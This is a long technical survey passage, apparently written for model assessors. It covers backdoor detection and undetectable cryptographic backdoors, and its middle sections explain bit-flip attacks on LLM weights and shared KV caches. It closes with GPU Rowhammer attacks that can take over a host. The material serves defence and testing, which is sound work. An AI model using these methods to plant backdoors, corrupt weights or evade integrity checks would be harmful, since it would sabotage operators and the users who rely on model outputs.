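Trigger inversion can also succeed on a model that nobody has tampered with. In *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022), Tao, Wang and colleagues downloaded 56 normally trained models and found 315 weaknesses that behave like backdoors, with at least one in every model. Existing scanners found at most 65 of them.

In one image classifier, a patch covering 0.9% of the picture caused the model to assign 93.82% of the 50,000 ImageNet validation pictures to a single class. A deliberately planted patch that Tao and colleagues used for comparison covered 4.6%. In a model that judged whether film reviews were positive, adding the word "tomatoes" changed the model's verdict on 90% of the test reviews. Tao and colleagues attribute these weaknesses mainly to the make-up of the training data. For instance, a model can learn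 to associate cows with grass because most pictures of cows include grass.

A positive result is therefore weak evidence of tampering. Even when the false-alarm rate is fairly low, most flagged models can be clean. Suppose 1% of the models in a public collection have backdoors, and a detector catches 88% of these but also flags 5% of clean models. Among 10,000 models, it flags 88 with backdoors and 495 without, so only 15% of the flagged models have one.

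To look for tampering, the tester should run the same search on clean models of the same design, trained on similar data. If the search finds equally small triggers in these models, the result is only weak evidence that the supplier tampered with the hospital's model. The hospital should fix the weakness in either case, since a patch that makes the model label urgent X-rays as routine is dangerous whoever caused the weakness. Tao and colleagues used further training to remove the weaknesses they studied, and accuracy fell by less than two percentage points.

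### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

A test that finds no backdoor does not guarantee that the model has none. Goldwasser and colleagues proved, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that a dishonest trainer can plant backdoors that no efficient detector can find. The trainer produces a secret key along with a classifier that has two possible answers. Anyone with the key can reverse the classifier's answer on any input by altering the input slightly. No efficient program can distinguish this classifier from an honestly trained one noticeably better than by guessing, where "efficient" means that the program's running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the classifier's size.

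One version of the theorem covers detectors with black-box access. It uses digital signatures, where a secret key produces signatures and a public key lets anyone check them. The trainer can add a signature checker to any classifier. The checker treats part of the input as a message and another part, such as the last digits of some numbers, as its signature. If the signature is valid, the checker reverses the classifier's answer, and otherwise it leaves the answer unchanged. Without the secret key, a detector could see a difference only by forging a valid signature.

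The proof assumes only that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Someone who opened the model file might notice the checker but couldn't find an input that activates it.

The white-box version is stronger, because the detector sees every weight and the training data. It applies to a specific method called random Fourier features. The network has one hidden layer, and its answer is the sign of a sum of terms

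wᵢ × cos(2π(gᵢ·x + bᵢ)).

An honest trainer draws the vectors gᵢ at random and trains only the weights wᵢ. The dishonest trainer does the same, but draws the vectors so that every gᵢ·k is close to a whole number plus one half, where k is the secret key. Adding k to an input then shifts every cosine by about half a cycle, which reverses the sign of every term in the sum and therefore of the answer. For example, cos(2π × 0.1) is 0.81 and cos(2π × 0.6) is −0.81.

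Inspecting the weights does not reveal the backdoor, because telling these vectors from honestly generated ones means solving a problem called continuous learning with errors. Earlier researchers had proved this to be as hard as certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Encryption meant to withstand quantum computers relies on such problems being hard, so an efficient detector would disprove assumptions that cryptographers already depend on.

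An attacker who uses this backdoor risks revealing its key, because anyone who obtains an input before and after the change can recover the key by subtracting one version from the other. The white-box proofs in the 2022 paper cover only networks with one hidden layer of random weights, so they don't show that such a backdoor would survive in a ResNet or a language model, where training adjusts all the layers. Khilar cites later constructions that extend undetectability to pre-trained image networks and, for some deep networks, to detectors with unlimited computing power.

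All of these constructions assume an attacker who does more than label data, so they are consistent with both Kaneko's theorem and the success of the scanners. The models in the scanner tests learned their backdoors from poisoned examples, so success on them is little evidence that the scanners would detect a backdoor planted by a trainer who uses cryptography.

A client can prevent some tampering by supplying the random numbers used in training and demanding a cryptographic proof that the trainer followed the agreed algorithm. Producing the proof takes considerably more work than the training. The proof also helps only a client who chose the algorithm and the data, not one who hired the trainer for their expertise.

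### Removing a backdoor without finding it

Defenders may not need to detect a backdoor to stop it from working. The 2022 paper proposed averaging the model's answers over noisy copies of an input. This works if the noise is much larger than the change that activates the backdoor, but an attacker who knows the noise level can plan for it.

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) showed in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* that, for some tasks, a defender can remove a backdoor's effects without detecting the backdoor. If the correct answers follow a linear rule f, then f(x) = f(x + u) − f(u) for any u. To label a suspicious input x, the defender picks u at random, asks the model about x + u and u instead of x, and subtracts the second answer from the first.

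If the inputs wrap around like the hours on a clock, each of these two questions on its own is completely random, whatever x is. If the model is wrong on 1% of random inputs, the result computed from its two answers is therefore wrong at most 2% of the time. Repeating this with new values of u and taking the majority result makes an error very unlikely. The attacker may have corrupted the model's answers at x and everywhere near it, but the defender asks about that region only by chance. For ordinary numerical inputs, which don't wrap around, the paper's method uses more carefully chosen random questions and combines the answers differently.

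The defence assumes nothing about how the trainer built the model and doesn't need its weights, and the defender can check the model's accuracy. But the correct answers must have a known structure. The paper's proofs cover answers close to a linear or polynomial function, and a class of yes-or-no functions that includes shallow decision trees. Nobody has shown that "urgent" and "routine" are related to the pixels of an X-ray in any of these ways, so the hospital can't rely on the guarantee. For networks in general, Reese and colleagues call completely removing a backdoor an unsolved problem, even when the defender has already found it.

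## Measuring what small changes to finished weights can do

Anyone who can change a model's weights after training can change its answers, even if the model worked correctly when training ended. To measure this risk, testers alter a few weights or bits in a copy of the finished model and record how many changes it takes to cause a given failure. This number depends heavily on the format in which the model stores its weights.

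### Why some bits matter more than others

Quantized models often store weights as signed eight-bit integers (INT8). The bits are worth −128, 64, 32, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1, following the same scheme as the four-bit weights in the small classifier. The number 3 is 00000011. Flipping its first bit, the sign bit, gives 10000011, which is −128 + 3 = −125, while flipping its last bit gives 2. The program multiplies each integer by one step size for the whole layer, so flipping one bit moves a weight by at most 128 steps.

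Many language models use 16-bit floating point instead, which works like scientific notation. In the FP16 format, one bit holds the sign, five hold an exponent e and ten hold a fraction m. An ordinary weight is then

± 2^(e − 15) × (1 + m/1024).

Guo, Chakrabarti and Fan (2025), in *SBFA*, use the number 0.5 as an example. Its exponent field is 14, or 01110 in binary, and its fraction field is zero.

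| Bit flipped in 0.5 | Result |
|---|---|
| Last fraction bit | 0.500488 |
| Sign bit | −0.5 |
| Last exponent bit | 1 |
| Top exponent bit | 32,768 |

In FP16, flipping the top exponent bit multiplies almost any weight smaller than 1 by 65,536. For a weight between 1 and 2, the same flip produces an exponent of 11111, which the format reserves for infinity and "not a number", so the model may crash. BF16, another 16-bit format, has eight exponent bits and seven fraction bits. Flipping its top exponent bit turns 0.5 into about 1.7 × 10^38.

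### Editing a saved model

The simplest edit to a model file changes a bias, a constant that the network adds to a score whatever the input is. Suppose the small classifier, whose score is 2a − b, gets a bias of −2. The scores of its three points change from 1, 5 and −1 to −1, 3 and −3. Of the three, only (1, 1) changes its label, but so does every other input that used to score between 0 and 2. Bai and colleagues describe two attacks from the same early work. The "single bias attack" changes a bias in this way, without regard to these side effects, while the "gradient descent attack" uses slopes to find changes that disturb other inputs less.

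In subnet replacement, the attacker overwrites a slice of the network with a small trigger detector and cuts the links between the new slice and its neighbours, so that ordinary activity doesn't set off the detector. The model loses whatever the old slice contributed, which is usually less in a wide network.

Garg, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Can Adversarial Weight Perturbations Inject Neural Backdoors?*, tested how small the changes can be. They continued training a finished model on clean examples and on copies containing a trigger. One part of the loss pushed the triggered copies towards the attacker's label, and the other kept the answers to clean inputs the same as the original model's. After each step they moved any weight that had strayed more than ε from its original value back to that limit. The trigger was the word "trigger" at the start of a film review, and the attacker's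 label was "positive". These are the results for a small convolutional network with a clean accuracy of 79.96% before the attack:

| Largest change to any weight, ε | Triggered reviews labelled positive | Clean accuracy afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 52.05% | 79.60% |
| 0.005 | 72.08% | 72.76% |
| 0.01 | 92.48% | 75.77% |
| 0.1 | 100% | 78.87% |

About half of the reviews get the label "positive" even without the trigger, so the first row shows that the trigger had almost no effect. Clean accuracy falls and then recovers as ε grows. Garg and colleagues suggest that training can achieve only the backdoor under a tight limit, but can also preserve clean accuracy under a looser one. A tester who tried only ε = 0.005 would wrongly conclude that the attack is weak and easy to notice.

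Any such edit changes the file's hash. But converting a model from one number format to another also changes the hash, and rounding shifts many weights slightly. Garg and colleagues point out that these rounding errors can hide a backdoor. A recipient who converts a model should check the hash before converting it.

### Searching for the critical bits

The average effect of random bit flips is a poor measure of the damage an attacker could do by choosing which bits to flip. *Rotated Robustness* (2026) reports 500 trials on OPT-125M, a small language model in INT8, each flipping about three in every 10,000 bits at random. Most trials left the model's perplexity near normal, but 26 raised it above 100, and one raised it to 6,442. A closer search found single bits that could cause such a failure on their own, and an attacker would look for those bits directly.

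The 2019 attack by Rakin and colleagues finds damaging bits with a method called progressive bit search:

1. Run a batch of labelled examples through the model and compute the slope of the loss for each stored bit.
2. In each layer, flip the bits with the steepest slopes, measure the loss, and restore them.
3. Compare the layers and keep the flip that raised the loss most.
4. Start again from the altered model, until accuracy is low enough.

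The slope for a bit is the slope for its weight multiplied by the bit's place value. Suppose a weight of 3 has a slope of −0.1, so the loss falls by 0.1 for each step the weight rises. Flipping the sign bit lowers the weight by 128 steps, for a predicted rise in loss of 12.8. Flipping the 64 bit raises the weight by 64 steps, for a predicted fall of 6.4. The method also measures the real loss, because slopes are reliable only for moves much smaller than 128 steps.

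Choosing one flip at a time can miss bits that do damage only when flipped together. According to *Attacking Graph Neural Networks with Bit Flips* (2023), the search moves on to combinations of two or more flips when no single flip helps the attack.

Bai and colleagues choose all the flips at once. They write the stored bits as a list b of zeros and ones, and look for an altered list b̂ that solves

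minimise over b̂: λ₁ L₁ + λ₂ L₂, with at most k bits changed.

L₁ is high when the attack fails, and L₂ is the cross-entropy on a few hundred ordinary pictures. They correspond to I_A and C_A in the common formula, with S_w turned into a hard limit.

For an attack on one picture, L₁ depends on the scores for the picture's original class and the attacker's target class. Suppose a panda picture scores 9 for "panda", 6 for "cat" and 2 for "ostrich", and the attacker wants the model to classify it as "ostrich". The reference point is 6, the highest score apart from the one for "panda". With a safety margin of 3, L₁ reaches zero when "ostrich" scores at least 9 and "panda" at most 3. The attack changes only the last-layer weights that feed these two classes.

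There are far too many combinations of bits to try them all, so Bai and colleagues let the bits take fractional values during the search. They require every value to lie between 0 and 1, and the whole list of values to lie on a sphere through the corners of the cube of possible values. With two bits, the cube is a square and the sphere is a circle. The two shapes meet only at the square's four corners, where each value is 0 or 1. Any list that meets both conditions therefore contains only 0s and 1s, and the researchers can use gradient methods to search for one.

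They compared methods by attacking 1,000 pictures one at a time on an eight-bit ResNet-18, which had a clean accuracy of 69.50%:

| Method | Attack success rate | Average flips | Clean accuracy afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining the last layer without a limit | 100% | 277,424 | 59.33% |
| Fault sneaking attack | 99.7% | 441 | 69.27% |
| Targeted bit-flip attack (T-BFA) | 79.3% | 24.57 | 68.71% |
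| Gradient descent attack | 100% | 18.54 | 69.26% |
| Integer programming | 100% | 7.37 | 69.41% |

For triggered pictures, their method succeeded 95.63% of the time with an average of 3.4 flips, while an earlier method needed 605 flips for 94.99%. The counts vary by network. On VGG-16, which is much wider, their method took about 70 flips and the earlier one about 165.

A low flip count can also mean that the trigger causes most of the attack's success. On a ResNet-20 for pictures of 32 by 32 pixels, a trigger of 6 by 6 pixels needed 14.9 flips and lowered clean accuracy from 92.16% to 51.84%. A trigger of 16 by 16 pixels, a quarter of the picture, succeeded 99.99% of the time with an average of 0.1 flips. In most of those runs the weights did not change, so the trigger was an adversarial patch. Testers should therefore try each trigger on the unaltered model before attributing its success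 to the flips.

### Language models that fail after one flip

Guo and colleagues looked for single weights that matter even in language models with billions of them. They scored each weight by multiplying its slope by the largest change that one bit flip could make to it. They left out flips that would take a weight outside its layer's normal range, since a check on weight values would detect those and a huge value might crash the program. They then tried the 100 highest-scoring flips on 100 test questions. This took about 18 minutes on one GPU for Qwen3-14B, which has 14 billion weights.

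The tests covered seven models and two benchmarks. In BF16, a single bit flip reduced accuracy to zero in all 14 combinations of model and benchmark. Random guessing would score about 25% on one of the benchmarks, MMLU, which has four options per question. An accuracy of zero therefore suggests that the damaged models had stopped giving usable answers, which an operator would soon notice.

In INT8, one bit flip was enough in 11 of the 14 cases. But the software that converted the models to INT8 left biases and some other small groups of numbers in floating point. When those could be flipped too, one flip was enough in all 14 cases. A model described as "eight-bit" may therefore still have some numbers in floating point.

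In *Has the Two-Decade-Old Prophecy Come True?*, Yan, Lu and colleagues (2025) searched Qwen and DeepSeek models in the common .gguf file format for single bits that cause particular kinds of failure when flipped. Flipping the bits selected for harmful answers produced such answers in 91.2% of samples. It also reduced average accuracy to 5.2%, compared with 57.3% after random flips, so the result was not a working assistant with its safety training removed.

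The two studies differ on whether smaller models are easier to damage. Yan and colleagues found that they are, whereas Guo and colleagues, using MMLU, found 40 critical bits in the BF16 version of Qwen3-14B and only 15 in Qwen3-4B. Guo and colleagues' comparison is weak evidence because they tried only 100 flips at a time, so their counts could not exceed 100.

### Searching without gradients or the victim's weights

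For these searches, the attacker needs the victim's weights and enough memory to compute gradients. *Invisible Hands* (Almalky, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack that needs neither. The attacker takes a public model with the same architecture as the victim's, runs any public text through it, and picks the layer that most changes the spread of the numbers passing through it. The attacker then ranks that layer's weights by size multiplied by the strength of the incoming signal, flips the top bit of the leading candidates on the public copy, and keeps the flips that do the most damage. Almalky, Wang and colleagues estimate that this takes 34 GB of memory for an eight-billion-weight Llama model, against 68 GB for methods that use gradients.

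In INT8, 16 or fewer bit flips were enough to ruin text generation in the models tested. In INT4, which uses four bits per weight, it took 1 to 24. Flips found using one set of school science questions also damaged performance on other tasks.

This matters for the hospital, where another customer on the shared GPU could download the starting model but not the fine-tuned one. Almalky and colleagues expect the critical positions to survive fine-tuning, but their experiments mainly varied the task and the text, which is weaker evidence than an attack on a separately fine-tuned copy. *Analyzing Single-Bit Flips on LLMs and Their Backbone-Matched VLMs* (2026) gives some evidence that flips transfer between related models. Flips chosen on language models also cut the accuracy of vision-language models built on them by at least half, without a new search.

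### Answers that don't end

Some attackers want a model to keep working but cost more. In *Groundhog Bit-Flip Attack*, Lin, Zheng and colleagues (2026) studied mixture-of-experts models, which contain many small subnetworks called experts and a router that picks a few of them for each token. Some experts are active mainly when the model produces the token that ends its answer. Flipping bits in the router, typically three for each of these experts, stops the router from picking them. The model then often keeps writing until it reaches its length limit, which raises the bill for a customer who pays by the token.

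Lin and colleagues say that the attack largely preserves answer quality, but in their results the loss of accuracy varied widely between models. In Mixtral, flips aimed at 37 experts made answers to a news-classification task about 26 times as long, while accuracy fell only from 83.8% to 80.0%. In DeepSeek-V2-Lite, flips aimed at six experts reduced accuracy on the same task from 81.0% to 38.0%. Its answers grew by an average of 38,400%, which was possible under the 1,024-token limit only because many of the normal answers were a few tokens long.

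The table compares typical results. All of them come from flips made in software.

| Study | Model | Number format | Flips | Damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guo and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | BF16 | 1 | MMLU accuracy from 68% to 0% |
| Guo and colleagues | Qwen3-14B | INT8 | 1 | MMLU accuracy from 79% to 8% |
| Guo and colleagues | Gemma3-12B | INT8 | 5 | MMLU accuracy from 64% to 4% |
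| Almalky and colleagues | Llama-2-7B | INT4 | 1 | MMLU accuracy from 39.5% to 23.5%; perplexity from 14 to 665 |
| Almalky and colleagues | Mistral-7B | INT4 | 24 | MMLU accuracy from 56.9% to 22.9%; perplexity from 14 to 139 |
| Lin and colleagues | Mixtral-8x7B | Not stated | 111 | Answers about 26 times as long |
| Lin and colleagues | DeepSeek-V2-Lite | Not stated | 18 | Answers about 385 times as long; accuracy from 81% to 38% |

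Research on bit-flip attacks against agents is newer. *Targeted Bit-Flip Attacks on LLM-Based Agents* (2026) is, by its own account, the first study of them. Its attacks exploit the several stages an agent goes through to complete a task.

### Flips in a model's working memory

As a language model reads a prompt, it also temporarily stores intermediate results for each token, called keys and values, in memory so that it doesn't have to compute them again. vLLM, a widely used program for running language models, shares these results among requests that begin with the same text, such as an assistant's standing instructions. A bit flip in the stored results changes neither the weights nor the input, so the common formula has no symbol for it, and checking the weights would not reveal it.

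Yamamoto and Matsuura (2026), in *Bit-Flip Vulnerability of Shared KV-Cache Blocks in LLM Serving Systems*, flipped single bits in Qwen3-8B's cached BF16 values, with 150 trials for each of the 16 bit positions. Flipping the last fraction bit changed 19.8% of the answers that used the shared text, and flipping the top exponent bit changed 91.9%. Flipping the top exponent bit produced nonsense in 127 of 150 trials. At 13 of the 16 positions, nonsense was very rare and the altered answers still read normally. In one altered answer, an instruction to label an atom "Hydrogen" or "Helium" became "Hydrogen" or "Oxygen".

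Many of the changed answers meant nearly the same as the originals, so these percentages are not error rates. The corrupted data kept changing answers at a steady rate over runs of 100 further requests. Requests that began with a different text were unaffected in all 120 trials of such requests, so an operator who watches average quality could miss the fault.

Yamamoto and Matsuura assumed that an attacker could flip any bit they chose. They say that nobody has yet shown a physical attack on these shared blocks. They reported the weakness to vLLM's maintainers, who declined the proposed fix because they did not find the scenario plausible in current deployments.

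### How simulations mislead

Most of these experiments let the attacker flip any bit. Real memory cells differ in whether they flip at all, and in which direction. *DeepHammer* (2020) takes this into account by checking each candidate against a list of the flips that the victim's memory allows and skipping the rest. The difference matters most for one-flip attacks. Suppose a model has 40 critical bits, each sits in a fixed cell, and one cell in 1,000 can flip the right way. The chance that the attacker can reach at least one critical bit is

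1 − 0.999^40 ≈ 4%.

A tester can get a more realistic estimate by repeating the search many times, each time treating a random set of bits as unavailable, and reporting how often the search still succeeds.

Testing only one number format is another common error, since the same model can have different weak points in BF16, INT8 and INT4. A failed search for damaging bit flips is also weak evidence of safety. An earlier attack that flipped only sign bits left Qwen-1.8B with 94% accuracy on a sentiment test after 500 flips. Guo and colleagues found a single bit flip that reduced that accuracy to zero.

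Some published figures exaggerate what a typical attack would achieve. Guo and colleagues, for example, report the best of three runs and measure the damage on the same small test set they used to choose the flips. This is reasonable for showing that a weakness exists, but not for estimating the damage from a typical attempt.

Weak checks on ordinary inputs make an attack look stealthier than it is. If a model gets 100 ordinary inputs right, its true failure rate could still be 3%, because a model that fails that often passes such a test about one time in 21. Even a large test can hide a failure concentrated in one class. The one-picture attack by Bai and colleagues lowered accuracy by 0.09 percentage points, or 45 of the 50,000 validation pictures. Each class has only 50 pictures, so those losses could in principle all fall in one class. Testers should report accuracy for each class. For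 language models they should also report the length of the answers, which would have revealed the attack on Mixtral at once.

### Making weights harder to attack

In their survey of defences, Wu and colleagues divide the methods for deployed models into those that make a model tolerate faults better and those that detect altered weights. Bai and colleagues tested two of the first kind on the eight-bit ResNet-18. One doubles the width of the network. The other, piece-wise clustering, adds a training penalty that removes weights close to zero.

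| Version | Clean accuracy before the attack | Flips for one chosen picture | Flips for triggered pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 69.50% | 7.37 | 3.4 |
| Twice as wide | 71.35% | 8.48 | 11.0 |
| Piece-wise clustering | 63.62% | 51.11 | 63.6 |

Both attacks still succeeded at least 95% of the time against every version. Clustering made them take much more work, but it lowered accuracy by almost six percentage points even without an attack. On the clustered version, the triggered attack lowered clean accuracy by about seven more points, which made it easier to notice. Doubling the width improved accuracy but roughly quadrupled the number of weights in most layers, and the attacker needed only a few more flips.

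Guarding only the most critical weights would take fewer resources than guarding all of them. When Almalky and colleagues protected the weights that their search had found in Mistral-7B, the next search needed more bit flips. But when Guo and colleagues excluded the most vulnerable component of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, they still found 18 other bits that could each break the model alone.

### Detecting altered weights

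A checksum is a short number computed from a block of weights, which the device can recompute while the model runs. A very simple checksum keeps the last eight bits of the sum of the block's INT8 weights. Flipping one sign bit changes the sum by 128, which the check detects. Flipping two changes it by 256, 0 or −256, so the last eight bits stay the same and the check misses the change. A cryptographic hash detects such paired flips but takes more computation.

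The overhead depends mainly on how often the device checks the weights. A conventional language model serving one request at a time reads nearly all its weights for every token, so a full check before each token would roughly double the amount of data read. Checking once a minute adds little overhead, but the model could give corrupted answers for up to a minute.

A fingerprint can also consist of the model's recorded answers to a fixed set of inputs, which lets the operator run the check without reading the weights. If an attack changes the label of 0.09% of pictures, a fingerprint made of labels for 100 random pictures has only about a 9% chance of detecting it. Recording raw scores makes changes easier to detect, because changing a class's last-layer weights shifts that class's score on almost every picture. The operator has to allow for small differences caused by hardware and rounding.

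Yamamoto and Matsuura protect the shared working memory by hashing each block when the model creates it and checking the hash before every reuse. This caught all 120 flips they made, with no false alarms. The model produced 13.80 tokens per second with the check and 13.69 without it, a difference within the noise. However, they measured one request at a time on a machine whose processors share memory. Most servers would have to copy each block, about 2.25 megabytes, from the GPU for every check, which would probably slow them more. A flip just after a check affects one batch of answers before the next check finds it.

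Detection helps only if the operator can restore the data. Software can recompute a damaged block of working memory from clean weights, but it needs a trusted copy to replace damaged weights. An attacker who can still reach the memory can flip the same bits again.

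## Finding out whether the hardware lets an attacker change weights

In the January 2024 preprint of their survey, Wu and colleagues judged that weight attacks had not yet succeeded against real systems. Researchers had already corrupted weights with Rowhammer, for instance in *DeepHammer*, but they did it in the main memory of laboratory computers. Most models run on GPUs, which have their own memory. Between the summers of 2025 and 2026, researchers published five attacks that flip bits in GPU memory, one of which works even with ECC turned on. An assessor who knows which bits of a model are critical now has to find out whether anyone could flip them on the machine that runs it.

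### Why repeated access flips bits

The main memory of computers and GPUs stores each bit as a small electric charge in a cell, and the cells are arranged in rows. To read anything in a row, the memory chip must open the whole row, and each opening makes a little charge leak from cells in nearby rows. If a program makes the chip open one row often enough, a cell in a neighbouring row can lose so much charge that its bit changes. Rules about which program may write where don't prevent this, because the program never writes to the neighbouring row.

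Charge also leaks without any attack, so the chip regularly rewrites every row. In GDDR6, the memory in many workstation GPUs, a full round takes at most 32 milliseconds. Each rewrite undoes the disturbance so far, so an attacker has to do all the damage between two rewrites. In *GPUHammer*, Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025) tested an NVIDIA A6000, a workstation card with 48 GB of GDDR6, and the weakest cell they found flipped after about 12,300 openings. The older DDR3 memory in PCs needed about 139,000, according to figures cited in *GDDRHammer* by Hu, Brown and colleagues. The number has fallen because cells have become smaller and more densely packed.

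Many chips therefore have an extra protection called target row refresh. The chip detects rows that are opened unusually often and rewrites their neighbours early. But it can track only a limited number of rows, about 16 in each bank (a block of rows) on the A6000, so an attacker can open many other rows to keep it from tracking the ones used in the attack.

### What ECC can repair

Refresh tries to prevent flips, while ECC deals with them afterwards. A very simple code with the same properties stores each bit as four copies, so 0 becomes 0000 and 1 becomes 1111:

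- After one flip, 0001 is still closest to 0000, and the memory restores it.
- After two flips, 0011 is equally far from both. The memory detects an error but can't tell what the bit was.
- After three flips, 0111 looks like 1111 with one error. The memory "repairs" it to the wrong value and counts a successful correction.

Real codes protect many bits together and need far less extra space. NVIDIA hasn't published its code, but Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026) infer from experiments in *GPUThor* that an A6000 keeps one check byte for every 16 bytes of data. Those 16 bytes can hold eight 16-bit weights. Three flips in the same 16-byte group could corrupt data without warning, even though a million flips would do no harm if each fell in a different group.

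### From eight flips to hundreds of thousands

GPUHammer was the first Rowhammer attack on a discrete graphics card. With ECC off, Lin and colleagues spent about 30 hours on each of four of the A6000's memory banks and found eight bits that would flip. They then tried four of these flips on five image classifiers with FP16 weights. They made 50 attempts per flip on each classifier, shifting the model in memory by a random distance before each attempt so that the flip hit a different weight.

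Two of the four flips always hit the top exponent bit of some weight, because FP16 weights start at every second byte. These flips reduced the accuracy of ResNet-50 from 80.26% to less than 0.1%. The other two hit fraction bits and hardly affected accuracy. The researchers reported only the worst of the 50 attempts, but with one of the damaging flips, about eight attempts were enough on average to destroy 99% of a model's accuracy. The attacker didn't choose the positions of the flips, and the attack failed on models with 32-bit weights because none of the known flips lined up with the top exponent bit.

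In spring 2026, three more attacks went after page tables instead of weights. A page table records which parts of memory a program may use. If a flip redirects one of its entries, the attacker's program can read and write memory that belongs to others. The three attacks differ in how far this takes the attacker:

- **GDDRHammer** gives an ordinary GPU program access to all of the GPU's memory and all of the host computer's. Hu and colleagues found flips on 16 of the 17 A6000 cards they tested, but on none of eight cards from the newer Ada generation.
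- **GeForge**, by an independent team, has a similar result. Tom's Hardware's *New GeForge and GDDRHammer attacks can fully infiltrate your system* reports 202 flips on an A6000 and 1,171 on an RTX 3060, a card for home computers. As Schneier, in *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips*, notes, GeForge and GDDRHammer work only if the owner has left the IOMMU off. The IOMMU is hardware that limits which parts of the host's memory a device can reach.
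- **GPUBreach** takes over the host even with the IOMMU on, by exploiting bugs in NVIDIA's driver. According to CyberInsider's *New GPUBreach attack achieves root access via memory corruption*, it can also leak a language model's weights and lower a model's accuracy by altering the code of cuBLAS, NVIDIA's library for matrix arithmetic.

An attacker who can write anywhere in GPU memory can overwrite any weight with any value, so they don't have to search for a few critical bits that happen to be flippable. The cuBLAS attack doesn't change the weights, so a checksum over them wouldn't detect it.

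GPUThor, published in August 2026, greatly increased the number of flips. The table lists the rates that Lin and colleagues compared, all with ECC off.

| Attack | Card | Flips per gigabyte |
|---|---|---|
| GPUHammer | A6000 | 16 |
| GeForge | A6000 | 18 |
| GPUBreach | A6000 | 45 |
| GDDRHammer | A6000 | 758 |
| GPUThor | A4000 | 72,768 |
| GPUThor | A4500 | 75,024 |
| GPUThor | A6000 | 114,488 |
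| GPUThor | A5000 | 377,552 |

The paper's headline figure, 23,500 times as many flips as GPUHammer, compares two different cards, an A5000 and an A6000. When the researchers ran both attacks on the same card, GPUThor produced 143 times as many flips on the A5000 and 2,602 times as many on the A6000. That still changes what an attacker can do in practice, since taking over an A6000 with ECC off took 21.9 hours with GPUHammer's method and 1.1 minutes with GPUThor's.

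### What GPUThor did with ECC on

Until GPUThor, turning on ECC stopped every known GPU attack, because the flips were too sparse for two to land in the same 16-byte group. With ECC off, GPUThor produced 387 double flips and two triple flips within these groups across the four cards. Of these, 306 doubles and both triples were on the A5000.

The researchers could turn on ECC only for the A6000, which they owned. The other three cards belonged to a cloud provider that didn't offer the setting. The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* says the attack takes over all four cards with ECC on, but the paper shows this only for the A6000.

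On that card, four banks produced 94 errors that ECC detected but could not correct, about one per hour of hammering. Each error stopped every program on the GPU and forced a reset. If a cloud operator needs 18 minutes to recover each time, the attack would keep the machine down for about 5.5 hours a day.

Lin and colleagues also gained full control of the host computer. After an uncorrectable error, the GPU keeps running for about 10 milliseconds, and programs can still use the damaged data. If the error has redirected a page-table entry, that is long enough to take over a host whose IOMMU is off. Of the 94 errors, 26 were in suitable positions. The researchers also found one triple bit flip that ECC changed to a wrong value. Because this error didn't stop the GPU, the takeover worked even with the IOMMU on. Preparing the attack took about four days, and the researchers had the machine to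 themselves.

None of the five GPU attacks has changed a chosen weight directly while ECC was on. GPUThor altered page tables, but changing a particular weight would be much harder. The attacker would need a triple flip in the weight's own group, and the false repair would also change a fourth bit. With only one such event in four banks, the chance of hitting a given critical bit is very small.

A takeover makes that difficulty less reassuring. The silent error let the researchers write anywhere in GPU memory, which would include a model's weights. After an uncorrectable error, the reset wipes the GPU's memory, but the attacker keeps control of the host and could edit the model file before the next load. The researchers didn't demonstrate either way of changing weights. An assessor can treat both as likely consequences of a takeover, but shouldn't cite GPUThor as a demonstrated attack on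 weights.

### Matching needed bits to flippable bits

An attacker without such control has to find memory cells that can flip at the exact locations of the bits the attack must change. Guo, Chakrabarti and Fan (2026), in *TFL*, studied this problem for an attack designed to make a language model answer a chosen question falsely and otherwise work normally. A single flip made Qwen3-8B name William Henry Harrison, the ninth US president, as the first. Making it also say that Chimborazo is the highest mountain took four flips in total. Less plausible answers took more flips. With made-up names for both the president and the mountain, the attack needed 32, and the model scored 0.52 on a reading test, compared with 0.76 after the four-flip attack.

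For the hardware part, the researchers followed *DeepHammer* and first listed the memory cells in a PC that could be flipped. They found 5,490,033, split almost evenly between cells that flip from 0 to 1 and cells that flip from 1 to 0. The attacker then influences where the operating system puts the model, so that the critical weights lie on suitable cells.

A PC's operating system usually allocates memory in pages of 4,096 bytes, or 32,768 bits. The attacker can affect which physical page holds a given part of the model, but not the order of the bits within the page. To change bit number 1,000 of a page from 0 to 1, they need a physical page whose cell number 1,000 flips from 0 to 1. There are 65,536 combinations of position and direction. If the 5.49 million cells were spread evenly over 8 GB, each combination would occur about 84 times, so the attacker could almost always find a match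 for one bit.

Flipping two critical bits in the same page is harder, because one physical page has to contain both of the right cells. On the same assumptions, the chance that at least one page in the 8 GB contains both is about 0.3%. An attacker may therefore find it easy to flip four bits in four different pages but impossible to flip two in one page.

GPUs usually have pages of 2 MB, which makes matching harder. If GPUThor's rate held across the whole A6000, the card would also have about 5.5 million flippable cells, but they would be spread over 33.6 million combinations of position in the page and flip direction. A given bit would have a match only about 15% of the time. This protection disappears if software places data in finer steps. GPUHammer's victims used a popular memory manager that allocates memory in steps of 256 bytes, so the attacker could shift the model in memory until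 a weight landed on the flippable cell.

The experiment with the PC is weaker evidence about deployed language models than the number of flippable cells suggests. Its main test machine had two 4 GB modules of DDR3, an old type of memory. Qwen3-8B takes about 16 GB in BF16, so the machine couldn't have held the whole model in memory. The work shows that a targeted attack needs few flips and that old PC memory has many cells that can be flipped, but it doesn't demonstrate the same attack on a language model running on a GPU.

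### What the manufacturers advise

NVIDIA responded to GPUHammer with a notice on 9 July 2025, quoted in IUCC's *Nvidia warns its GPUs*. The company advised customers to turn on ECC for workstation and data-centre products in seven families, according to TechSpot's *Nvidia workstation GPUs fall to first-ever GDDR6 Rowhammer bit-flip attack*. AMD took a similar position in its notice, *GPUHammer*, pointing to its ECC support for GDDR6.

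GPUThor made that advice insufficient, and NVIDIA issued a new notice on 21 August 2026. OSG (2026), a network that shares computing power for research, summarised the notice. NVIDIA now recommends using ECC and the IOMMU together, monitoring for memory errors and reviewing who shares each GPU. It recommends data-centre products for systems that need more assurance. A driver update alone doesn't solve the problem, because the weakness is in the memory chips.

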